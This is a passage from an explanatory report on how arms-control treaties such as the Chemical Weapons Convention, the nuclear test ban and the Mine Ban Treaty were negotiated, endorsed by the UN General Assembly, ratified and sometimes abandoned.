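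Chemical companies mostly did not organise resistance to inspections, although they could have. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, representatives of the world's chemical industry declared their support for a ban, and the Assembly recalled this declaration in its resolution. The main American trade association later lobbied for ratification. Companies had an interest in distancing themselves from poison gas and, once the text included trade rules, in keeping their export markets. Negotiators addressed some of the companies' concerns by adding an annex on confidential information.

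These incentives help explain why industrial states joined and why ratification sped up as the deadline approached. They explain less about why many poor or very small countries eventually joined. Those countries had no chemical weapons to give up and little industry to inspect, so membership placed almost no burden on them, and they may also have thought the ban was right.

The biological convention offers a rough comparison, since the Assembly commended both treaties and both demanded little of most states. In September 2015 the chemical convention had 192 members and the biological one 173, even though the biological convention had opened for signature two decades earlier. The figures come from *becoming the largest weapon control treaty*, on the specialist blog The Trench. Endorsement cannot explain the difference, because both treaties had it. The chemical convention's trade rules might,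 as might the end of the Cold War or the OPCW's permanent staff, who could help governments join. But the biological convention has since reached almost the same membership without inspections or trade penalties, so these incentives seem to have affected how soon states joined more than whether they joined.

### The states outside and Syria

The convention still had 193 parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The UN also has 193 members, but this is a coincidence, since a few parties, such as the Holy See, are not UN members. Four states are outside the convention, according to an OPCW paper reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

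South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and is not a serious chemical weapons concern. North Korea, widely believed to have a large stockpile, has almost no contact with the OPCW. Egypt still holds the position it set out for the Arab Group in 1992, that it should not give up chemical weapons while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chemical convention treats all states equally, but Egypt judges it together with the nuclear treaty, and an Assembly resolution on chemical weapons could not settle that complaint. Most other Arab states shared the complaint but joined anyway.

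Israel told the Assembly in 1992 that it wanted safeguards against abuse of the convention and a guarantee that every member could be elected to the organisation's bodies. Election was a real difficulty for Israel because the convention distributes Council seats through regional groups, and Israel then belonged to none. Some of its neighbours also had chemical weapons and had not signed the convention.

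Egypt was a member of the Conference on Disarmament during the negotiations, and Israel and North Korea were among the 45 other states that took part. Having a say in the drafting was therefore not enough to make any of the three become a party to the convention, just as it had not made Chile and Colombia ratify the nuclear treaty early.

Several holdouts in the region joined only after their security or their government changed. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a settlement with the United States and Britain, and Iraq joined in 2009, after the American invasion had removed Saddam Hussein.

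Syria joined the convention under an explicit threat of force. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed large numbers of civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria in response. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. *Syria* (McBain, 2013) reports that on 10 September the country's foreign minister said it would sign the convention, admit inspectors and disclose its stockpile. Syria acceded four days later, and the Security Council made the removal of the weapons binding before the end of the month. Two decades of Assembly approval and almost universal membership had not persuaded Syria to join or disarm. But the treaty gave Syria and the great powers an existing set of rules and inspectors, and a deal would have been harder to reach so quickly without them.

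Syria gave up much of its arsenal but lied about the rest. OPCW investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. After the fall of the Assad government in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors into places they had never been able to enter. A UN disarmament official told the Security Council in January 2026 that more than 100 sites besides the 26 Syria had declared might have been involved in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared weapons, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

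## The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, whether for weapons or for peaceful purposes such as excavation. India blocked it in Geneva in August 1996, and less than three weeks later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and nine of those ratifications are missing.

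### India's objections

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still allowed underground tests, and talks on a complete ban between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1977 to 1980 produced no treaty. Multilateral negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament began only in January 1994, with the Assembly's unanimous support. In December 1995 the Assembly adopted resolution 50/65, which India backed and which called for a treaty that states could sign by the following September.

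India wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within a set time, but they refused. The draft banned only explosions, so countries with advanced laboratories could keep improving their weapons through computer simulation and other experiments. India had long made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

India also wanted to keep its own nuclear option. Its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament on 20 June 1996 that India could not accept "any restraints on its capability" while others refused to disarm. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere". *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a test-ban campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, gives his view some support. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who was prime minister for 12 days that May, reportedly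 authorised nuclear tests but lost office before they could take place.

On 8 August India proposed that the treaty take effect after any 65 states had ratified it, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention. India still would not have signed, but the other states could have gone ahead without it. The nuclear powers would not reopen the entry-into-force clause, and India carried out its threat to block the text.

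### Article XIV and the 44 states

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all the states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. The annex names the 44 states that took part in the Conference on Disarmament as members on 18 June 1996 and that, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was a way to include eight states without singling them out: the five recognised nuclear powers, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear capabilities and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

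In March 1996, Britain had suggested a formula covering only those eight. Japan and South Africa feared that it would make the three newcomers look like legitimate nuclear powers, and Egypt objected to anything that might make Israel look like one. Israel and India disliked being singled out.

Most negotiators would have preferred a more flexible condition. Japan suggested 30 ratifications, and Australia and Indonesia 60. The United States wanted all five nuclear powers to ratify, but proposed that if other required states held out, those that had ratified could meet and waive the requirement. Johnson attributes the rigid clause mainly to Britain, Russia and China, with support from Egypt and Pakistan:

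- Britain saw the treaty chiefly as a way to stop nuclear weapons spreading, and argued that a simple count would not guarantee that the states that mattered joined.
- China wanted limits on India, its neighbour and potential rival.
- Pakistan would not accept a ban unless India did.
- Egypt and other Arab states wanted to bind Israel.
- Russia's reasons are less clear, but it may have thought that China would stay out if India did.

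It is uncertain whether the treaty would have failed without the clause. A former American official recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if Geneva missed its deadline, the five powers should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If the memo existed, Russia could have accepted a treaty that did not depend on India.

The chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, made matters worse with his first draft in May. It required ratification by every state due to host certain monitoring facilities, so India withdrew its stations from the planned network on 26 June. Two days later Ramaker replaced that list with the one based on reactors. President Clinton raised the problem with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit that week, and the British government told its ambassador to be more flexible, but by then the text was almost settled.

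India's ambassador to the United Nations, Prakash Shah, called the clause "implied coercion" (United Nations, *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India*, 1996). He said that a state is free to refuse a treaty, but that this one could not become law without India. India also feared that Article XIV might lead to sanctions, because it provided for a conference at which states would consider measures to speed up ratification. Ramaker said for the record that every state remained free to decide and that the article did not refer to enforcement by the Security Council.

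Ramaker was legally right, because the clause placed no obligation on a state that stayed out, but India had reason to expect political pressure. At a meeting in June, the British ambassador reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". India's foreign minister was less convincing when he told parliament that negotiators had introduced the clause only after India refused to sign (Gujral (1996), in *Statement re*). The list of 44 was new, but the May draft had already made the treaty depend on India.

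The clause also gave India more power than it had asked for. Shah complained that negotiators had handed 44 countries "an unwanted veto". The American analyst George Perkovich had warned in early June that requiring India's ratification was self-defeating if India was unlikely to join.

### From Geneva to New York

On 16 August Ramaker's committee adopted a report that left out the treaty and recorded that there was no consensus on it. India, supported by Iran, stopped the Conference from sending even that report to the Assembly's then-current session.

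Just before the Conference's meeting closed on 22 August, the Belgian ambassador interrupted a speech of thanks to ask that the draft treaty be issued as an official document. The Conference's president recorded the decision before anyone objected. A few hours later in New York, Australia's ambassador to the United Nations, Richard Butler, asked for the Assembly to meet. Australia had the Belgian document circulated there and attached it to a resolution.

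When Butler introduced the resolution on 9 September, it had 126 sponsors, more than two thirds of the Assembly's 185 members. India had drafted amendments, including one to Article XIV, but dropped them because they could not pass. Butler asked members to adopt the text unchanged. The Marshall Islands, where 67 nuclear weapons had been exploded, had been unable to raise its concerns in the Conference on Disarmament because it was not a member. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *123rd plenary meeting* (1996), its delegate agreed not to propose amendments. States outside the Conference therefore had a vote but little chance to change the text. The sponsors already had their majority when the debate began, whereas in 1968 the superpowers had altered the Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York to gain support.

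In resolution 50/245, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, asked the Secretary-General to open it for signature and called on all states to join. Bhutan, India and Libya voted against the resolution on 10 September. Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained, and the Assembly's official voting record, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996), lists 19 members as not voting. In December, according to United Nations (1996), India cast the only vote in the Assembly against a paragraph welcoming the treaty's adoption.

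This isolation did not change India's position. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force while it contained Article XIV. Inter Press Service reported that she had already called the expected victory a "hollow achievement".

### Going round the consensus rule

Shah denied that India had abused the rules in Geneva. He said the Conference worked by consensus and had correctly reported that it had not reached one, so the states that took the text elsewhere were the ones breaking the rules. He also argued that resolution 50/65 allowed the Assembly to reconvene only to endorse a treaty that the Conference had approved.

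He also complained of inconsistency. Most members of the Conference had wanted a committee on nuclear disarmament, but one or two countries had blocked it. The majority had respected that veto rather than try to negotiate disarmament in New York.

Several governments that supported the treaty disliked how it reached the General Assembly. Zimbabwe called the method "procedurally wrong" but voted yes because an end to test explosions would remove the danger of fallout, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *124th plenary meeting* (1996). Egypt also voted yes, though it thought more time might have produced agreement in Geneva. Malaysia feared that the move would weaken the Conference, and also protested that the Conference excluded too many states. China and the European Union both said that the move should not become a precedent.

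Butler replied that the Assembly had created the Conference, guided its work and unanimously asked it for this treaty. He argued that if one member could keep the treaty from reaching the Assembly, the Assembly would have surrendered its authority to a smaller body. He overstated the Assembly's control over the Conference, but his conclusion does not depend on that claim, because the Assembly can take up disarmament whether or not the Conference agrees.

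Butler also said that India had every right to refuse the treaty, but not to stop others from having one. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) makes a similar case for moving talks on autonomous weapons out of a consensus forum. The argument works best when the other states can go ahead alone, which they could not do in 1996 because their own text required India's ratification before the treaty could enter into force.

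Shah's complaint about consistency was harder to answer. Supporters could say that adopting a finished text with one opponent was different from starting talks that nuclear powers rejected. But the Assembly eventually convened talks on a nuclear weapons ban without those powers, in 2017, and states have since taken other texts from consensus forums to the Assembly.

### The Senate vote of October 1999

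Clinton was the first leader to sign, on 24 September 1996, and sent the treaty to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up. In the autumn of 1999 Democrats pressed for action. The Republican leaders had quietly gathered enough votes to defeat the treaty, and they agreed to hold a vote within about two weeks. Clinton then asked for a delay, as did 62 senators in a letter, but a small group of opponents would not consent.

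On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one voting "present". Approval needed 67 votes. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

The debate was largely about two technical questions:

| Question | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Could the United States detect cheating? | A country could hide a small test, for instance by setting it off in a large underground cavity that muffled the shock | Tests small enough to hide would have limited military value, and the treaty would add monitoring stations and on-site inspections |
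| Would American weapons stay reliable without tests? | Warheads were ageing, and simulations and laboratory experiments had not yet proved an adequate substitute | The United States knew more than any rival from over 1,000 past tests, and could withdraw if it had to test again |

The attack on verification surprised Johnson, because American negotiators had obtained everything they considered essential for it. The argument over reliability was partly about the future, and the treaty's supporters have since proved largely right. In 2012 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the country could maintain its weapons without explosive tests if it kept funding the necessary work.

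Five days before the Senate voted, the leaders of France, Britain and Germany publicly urged it to ratify the treaty. Their appeal and the Assembly's 158 votes in favor did not persuade the Republicans whose votes Clinton needed.

Because of Article XIV, the Senate also faced no deadline like the one that had helped the Chemical Weapons Convention pass in 1997. The test ban could not take effect without American ratification, so senators could reject it without leaving the United States outside a treaty that was in force. Party politics probably mattered too, as relations between Clinton and Senate Republicans had worsened since his impeachment trial in early 1999.

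### Russia's reversal and talk of new tests

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In October 2023 President Putin suggested that Russia could revoke its ratification to match the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Parliament passed the law revoking it without opposition, and Putin signed it on 2 November. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said that it would not test unless the United States did. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice to withdraw and cite extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests.

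The treaty therefore still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The number was also nine at the end of 2008. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia's withdrawal brought the number back to nine.

The risk of renewed testing has grown. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then told officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

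In February 2026 an American official told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it. The head of the treaty's organisation in Vienna said that its monitoring network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. This does not rule out a test, because a very small or muffled explosion could fall below the level the network can reliably identify. On-site inspections might have helped, but they cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

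### What the treaty does without being in force

More than 70 countries signed the treaty in the first week, and 142 had signed by March 1997. By early 2026 it had 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, far more than most treaties need to take effect.

The signatories also set up a preparatory organisation, which has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network monitors the ground, oceans and air for shock waves, and samples the air for radioactive material. The organisation's head wrote, in a comment printed in Johnson's book, that 20 stations around the world detected North Korea's low-yield test in 2006, when the network was only 60 percent complete.

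Nuclear tests have become rare. Countries carried out more than 2,000 between 1945 and 1996. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. From then until the end of 2025, the only known nuclear explosions were six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty does not fully explain the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, partly because the Cold War was ending. Countries with long experience of testing also had less need for it as computer models improved. China's behaviour is better evidence that the treaty mattered. China tested throughout the negotiations, and other governments had feared that it would continue until the treaty took effect. Instead, it carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium from the next day. The approaching treaty probably influenced that decision, but the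 Assembly had not yet voted.

India's 1998 nuclear tests show that the majority had limited influence over a government that had rejected the treaty. India has not tested since, but it still has not signed the treaty.

### What the majority could and could not do

The Assembly vote overcame India's veto of the text. It allowed states to sign within two weeks, made the Secretary-General the depositary and made it possible to start building the monitoring network. Without the vote, supporters could have organised a separate signing conference, but they would have had to persuade states to accept a text that the Conference on Disarmament had failed to approve. The Assembly was an existing forum in which almost every government could take part.

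The vote did not predict well which of the most important states would ratify the treaty. Of the nine whose ratifications are now missing, only India voted against the resolution. The United States, Russia, China, Egypt and Pakistan all voted for it. Pakistan's ambassador said at the time that his country would vote yes but would not sign until its regional situation allowed. Of the eight states that opposed the resolution or abstained, Cuba, Lebanon, Libya and Tanzania have ratified the treaty.

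In principle, the Assembly could also have adopted a text with an easier condition for entry into force. The draft's sponsors did not try, because it was a bargain that included the nuclear powers, and Russia had warned that it would seek changes if anyone reopened the text. The majority could outvote India, but a treaty to stop nuclear testing would have been worth much less without the countries that had carried out most of the tests.

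The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have entered into force long ago if it had required 65 ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, since 148 states had ratified it by the end of 2008. Johnson argues that a treaty in force gradually draws in countries that stayed out, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with China and France. But India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years. An easier condition for the test-ban treaty would have given the states that ratified it a binding ban and a right to request inspections of one another, even if India never joined.

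## Treaties with and without endorsement compared

The General Assembly approved all four main weapons treaties, so assessing what its approval added requires looking at other treaties as well. States joined the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests and the 1997 treaty on landmines faster than any of the main four, although the Assembly had not approved either text before it opened for signature. States largely ignored two others that the Assembly had sent them. Endorsement was therefore not sufficient for wide membership and probably not necessary, but these treaties also differed in who backed them and what they required.

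### Twelve treaties

The table gives votes in the order yes, no, abstain. It counts whole months from the day each treaty opened for signature.

| Treaty and year opened | States drafting | Assembly's act and vote | Ratifications needed | Months to entry into force | Ratifications after 5 and 10 years | Parties in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 12 | None | All 12 drafters | 18 | 14; 16 | About 58 |
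| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 | Asked for such a ban in 1962; approved the text only once it was in force | The 3 drafters | 2 | 99; 104 | About 125 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 17 | Commended, 95–4–21 | 43, including 3 depositaries | 20 | 78; 102 | 190, or 191 with North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About 25 | Commended, 110–0–1 | 22, including 3 depositaries | 35 | 73; 94 | 189 or 190 |
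| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | About 30 | Referred to states for signature, 96–8–30 | 20 | 16 | About 35; about 50 | 78 |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | 47 | Adopted without a vote | 5 | 54 | 5; 7 | 17 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 39, with 45 others taking part | Commended without a vote | 65 | 51 | About 105; about 147 | 193 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | About 60 | Adopted, 158–3–5 | 44 named states | Not in force | About 80; about 135 | 178 ratifications |
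| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | About 90 | Asked for a ban in 1996, 156–0–10; invited states to sign days after opening | 40 | 14 | 130; 156 | 162 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 107 | Noted the text without a vote | 30 | 19 | 83; 103 | 112 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Open to all UN members | Adopted, 154–3–23 | 50 | 18 | About 95; about 113 | About 116 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 124 at the final vote | Convened the talks, 113–35–13 | 50 | 40 | 66; not yet due | About 75 |

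The five- and ten-year ratification counts for the treaties on non-proliferation, biological weapons, the limited test ban, landmines and cluster munitions come from the Dutch government's lists of when each state ratified, such as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the prohibition of the development, production and stockpiling bacteriological (biological)*. These lists leave out a few states, such as East Germany for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a count may be one or two too low.

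### What the months measure

The three main treaties now in force took progressively longer to enter into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months and 4 days, from its opening on 1 July 1968 to 5 March 1970, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The biological convention took 35 months and 16 days, from 10 April 1972 to 26 March 1975, and the chemical convention took 51 months and 16 days, from 13 January 1993 to 29 April 1997. Open dissent in the Assembly fell from 25 states in 1968 to one in 1971 and none in 1992, so a more united Assembly did not bring these treaties into force sooner.

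Much of the difference in how long the treaties took to enter into force comes from their rules on entry into force. The biological convention had its 22nd ratification in July 1973, less than 15 months after opening for signature, but could not enter into force until the depositaries had ratified, more than 20 months later. The chemical convention reached 65 ratifications after 45 months, and its text required another 180 days before entry into force. By the Dutch Treaty Database's dates, the Non-Proliferation Treaty had 65 ratifications after about 32 months. The chemical convention therefore took about 13 months longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to reach 65 ratifications, though it took 31 months longer to enter into force.

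The next table compares the treaties more fairly by using the same threshold, 40 ratifications, for each. It also divides each treaty's five-year count by the UN's membership at the time, to adjust for the growing number of states. These shares are rough because a few parties were not UN members.

| Treaty | Assembly approved the text before it opened | Months to 40 ratifications | Five-year count as share of UN membership |
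|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | No | 8 | 80% |
| Mine Ban Treaty | No | 9 | 68% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | 20 | 59% |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | No | 21 | 43% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | 35 | 50% |

The two treaties that were ratified fastest had no prior endorsement from the Assembly, which makes it hard to argue that a treaty needs endorsement to be ratified quickly. Five treaties are too few to show that endorsement slows ratification, and nobody has suggested why it would.

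### Treaties that opened without approval

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow in July 1963. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 governments signed within about two months, according to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space*. India, which later rejected both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the complete test ban, ratified on the day the treaty took effect. Countries without nuclear weapons had to give up almost nothing to join, and they could expect less radioactive fallout. France and China did not join, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

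In November 1962, however, the Assembly had recommended that the nuclear powers immediately ban tests in these three environments if they could not agree to end all tests. It noted the treaty with approval a year later, after nearly every government that would ever sign had done so. The three drafters therefore had something close to a mandate, but no endorsement that could have influenced the signatures.

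The General Assembly did not endorse the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries with research programmes in Antarctica wrote in Washington in 1959. The treaty bars military activity and nuclear explosions there, and suspends disputes over territory. Any UN member may join, but only the original twelve and countries that do substantial research in Antarctica take part in decisions. Few states had a reason to join on those terms, and after ten years there were 16 parties.

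The Antarctic Treaty is also the best example of what may happen when drafters leave the Assembly out. In the early 1980s, when the parties were negotiating rules for mining, Malaysia led a campaign in the Assembly against what it saw as a club of rich countries running a continent that should belong to everyone. From 1985 the Assembly passed critical resolutions by vote, and most treaty parties refused to vote. As a partial concession, the parties admitted more countries to decision-making, including India and China. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining altogether, though this owed much to environmental campaigners and a change of policy by Australia and France. The Assembly returned to consensus in 1994, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011. The lack of endorsement had led to a decade of argument, but no party left, and membership grew throughout the dispute.

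The Mine Ban Treaty grew out of frustration with landmine talks held by consensus under a UN-sponsored convention on conventional weapons. The talks ended in 1996 with restrictions that many governments thought too weak. Canada then invited states to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. About 90 governments negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 signed that December, according to CMAC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the treaty, emphasises that the process took place outside the United Nations but with help from its agencies and officials.

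The Mine Ban Treaty was popular because most armies could do without the weapon, the injuries to civilians were terrible and easy to show, and poor countries could hope for help in clearing their land. The treaty's main weakness is the absence of some states. The 35 states outside it include China, India, Russia and the United States, according to *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, a November 2026 report by the news agency AFP, published by Boursorama.

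Norway and other governments used the same method for the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, attribute its success to a goal agreed in advance, a two-year deadline, the option of voting and the inclusion of campaign groups. Its membership has grown more slowly than that of the landmine treaty. Vanuatu became the 112th party in March 2026 (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM*), and about a dozen signatories, including Indonesia and Kenya, have not ratified it (Dutch Treaty Database, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*). Fewer countries had suffered from cluster munitions than from mines, and more of the states that owned them thought them useful.

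### Endorsed treaties that few states joined

The environmental modification convention forbids hostile use of techniques that manipulate nature, such as causing earthquakes or changing the weather. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, and it went through the Geneva negotiating body, as the biological convention had earlier. The Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1976, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1978), and it opened for signature on 18 May 1977, according to ECOLEX's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or any other Hostile Use*.

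Nearly half a century later, the environmental modification convention has 78 parties, and 16 of its 48 signatories have not ratified it, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. One reason more states have not joined is that the ban covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Mexico argued that this would make smaller-scale environmental warfare look acceptable, and it voted against the resolution. The Assembly "referred" the text to states for their consideration, whereas it had commended the nuclear and biological treaties. Most governments also had no such techniques and did not expect anyone to use them, so they had little reason to take up parliamentary time with ratification.

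The Moon Agreement did much worse, although the Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 1979. The UN's committee on outer space, which then had 47 members and worked by consensus, had spent most of the 1970s on the text. The agreement declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits parties to set up an international system for sharing them once mining becomes feasible. American space enthusiasts and companies feared that this would rule out private mining and lobbied the Senate against the agreement. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed. Countries without space programmes had little to gain from a system that the space powers had rejected. The agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force, but getting them took four and a half years.

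By contrast, the United States drafted the Artemis Accords of 2020, a set of principles for space exploration, with a few partners and did not seek the Assembly's approval. The accords accept the extraction of resources. More than 50 countries had signed them within about five years. They are not legally binding, so signing them commits a state to less than ratifying a treaty does, and they also offer cooperation with the American space programme. Saudi Arabia signed them in 2022 and left the Moon Agreement in January 2024.

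### Treaties on which the Assembly took the lead

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess whether weapons they export could be used for serious crimes, such as genocide or attacks on civilians. The UN conference negotiating it worked by consensus, and on 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later. Australia had used the same route for the nuclear test ban in 1996, but the outcome for the Arms Trade Treaty was very different. Any 50 ratifications would bring it into force, so the three objectors could not hold it up, and it took effect after 18 months.

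Votes in the Assembly again did not reliably predict which of the largest exporters would join. European exporters such as France, Germany and Britain joined the treaty early. China, Russia and India all abstained, but China joined in 2020, while Russia and India have stayed out. The United States voted yes and signed, but in 2019 President Trump announced that it would not ratify.

The Assembly was most closely involved in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It voted in December 2016 to open negotiations, over the objections of most nuclear-armed states, and the conference it convened approved the text in July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, cast the vote against. No nuclear-armed state took part, and none has joined the treaty.

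The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons adds few obligations for the states that have joined it, since nearly all of them had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states stay out mainly because of how the nuclear powers would react. In October 2020, with the 50th ratification close, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified and urged them to withdraw. About 120 states vote each year for an Assembly resolution supporting the treaty, but only about 75 are parties. Some of the remaining 45 or so may simply have slow parliaments, but the gap still shows that voting for a treaty is much easier than ratifying it.

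### The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty

Until 2025 no state had left the Mine Ban Treaty. In March of that year the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended withdrawal, arguing that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had greatly increased (Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland reached the same conclusion in April. All five gave formal notice between June and August, and their withdrawals took effect six months later, on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

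Ukraine is still a party but announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty while it fought Russia. The treaty does not allow suspension, and a party at war cannot complete a withdrawal. Ukraine has since made and used new mines in violation of the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other parties rejected the suspension at their December 2025 meeting and expressed regret over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought that wording too weak.

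The evidence suggests that the five countries left because of geography rather than the treaty's irregular origins. All five border Russia, which never joined. They had also been slow to join. According to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, none of them was among the 130 states that had ratified within five years, and Finland and Poland waited until 2012. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. It explained that it had signed early in the hope that its neighbours would follow, but that Russia had instead invaded Ukraine and used the weapons widely. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, said that no state had previously renounced a global humanitarian treaty.

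Endorsement has not prevented withdrawals either. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The Russian threat did not stop states elsewhere from joining the Mine Ban Treaty. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, during a conflict, after citing its security situation as the obstacle for two decades (Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026)). Overall membership still fell from 166 to 162.

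### Was endorsement sufficient?

The Assembly's approval alone does not seem to have been enough to get states to ratify. The Assembly approved both the biological and the environmental modification conventions, which had the same sponsors and came from the same forum five years apart. Neither had inspectors, and neither required most states to give anything up. Yet after ten years the biological convention had 94 ratifications and the environmental one about 50.

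Endorsement may persuade governments only when it is broad, and the Assembly was divided in 1976, when 38 states voted against the text or abstained. But governments that disliked the text may also have withheld both their votes and their ratifications. Neither explanation fits the Moon Agreement as easily, because the Assembly adopted it without any objection. The same committee had earlier produced the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the Assembly commended unanimously and which now has nearly 120 parties. Since both texts came from the same forum and received the same kind of approval, the difference in ratification must have another cause, most likely what each treaty required of the space powers.

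The 1996 test ban treaty fails in a different way, because it has not entered into force. Its 178 ratifications would be a success for most treaties, but the Assembly's approval could not secure the nine it still needs.

### Was it necessary?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions each gained more than 100 parties without prior General Assembly approval of their texts. Endorsement was therefore not strictly necessary, but this finding is narrower than it looks for anyone planning a treaty drafted by a few governments.

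Scores of governments negotiated the bans on mines and cluster munitions and could vote on the wording, so they had less need for the Assembly's approval. Only the Limited Test Ban Treaty was drafted by a very small group and gained wide membership without prior approval of its text, and the Assembly had already recommended such a treaty, as it had with landmines. The Antarctic Treaty is the only one in the table that a small group wrote with no mandate or endorsement. It drew few members and later faced a long challenge, but its drafters never designed it for universal membership, so its small membership is little evidence of what endorsement would have added.

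The Limited Test Ban Treaty has also gained only about 20 parties since its tenth anniversary, many of them newly independent states, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty has gained almost 90. The simpler explanation is that new states had little reason to join the older treaty once atmospheric testing had ended and a complete test ban was available, but endorsement might instead have a slow effect that early counts miss.

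### What else differed

Great-power support is the most obvious alternative explanation. Washington and Moscow both supported all four main treaties when they opened, as well as the limited test ban, which was ratified by far the fastest. But they also supported the environmental modification convention, and the Mine Ban Treaty gathered 130 ratifications in five years without the support of either. Great powers seem to matter less for the number of parties than for which states join and whether joining is worth much to the others. They can also help a treaty without joining it. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but Abramson describes the country as the world's largest funder of mine clearance, one of the benefits the treaty promised to affected countries.

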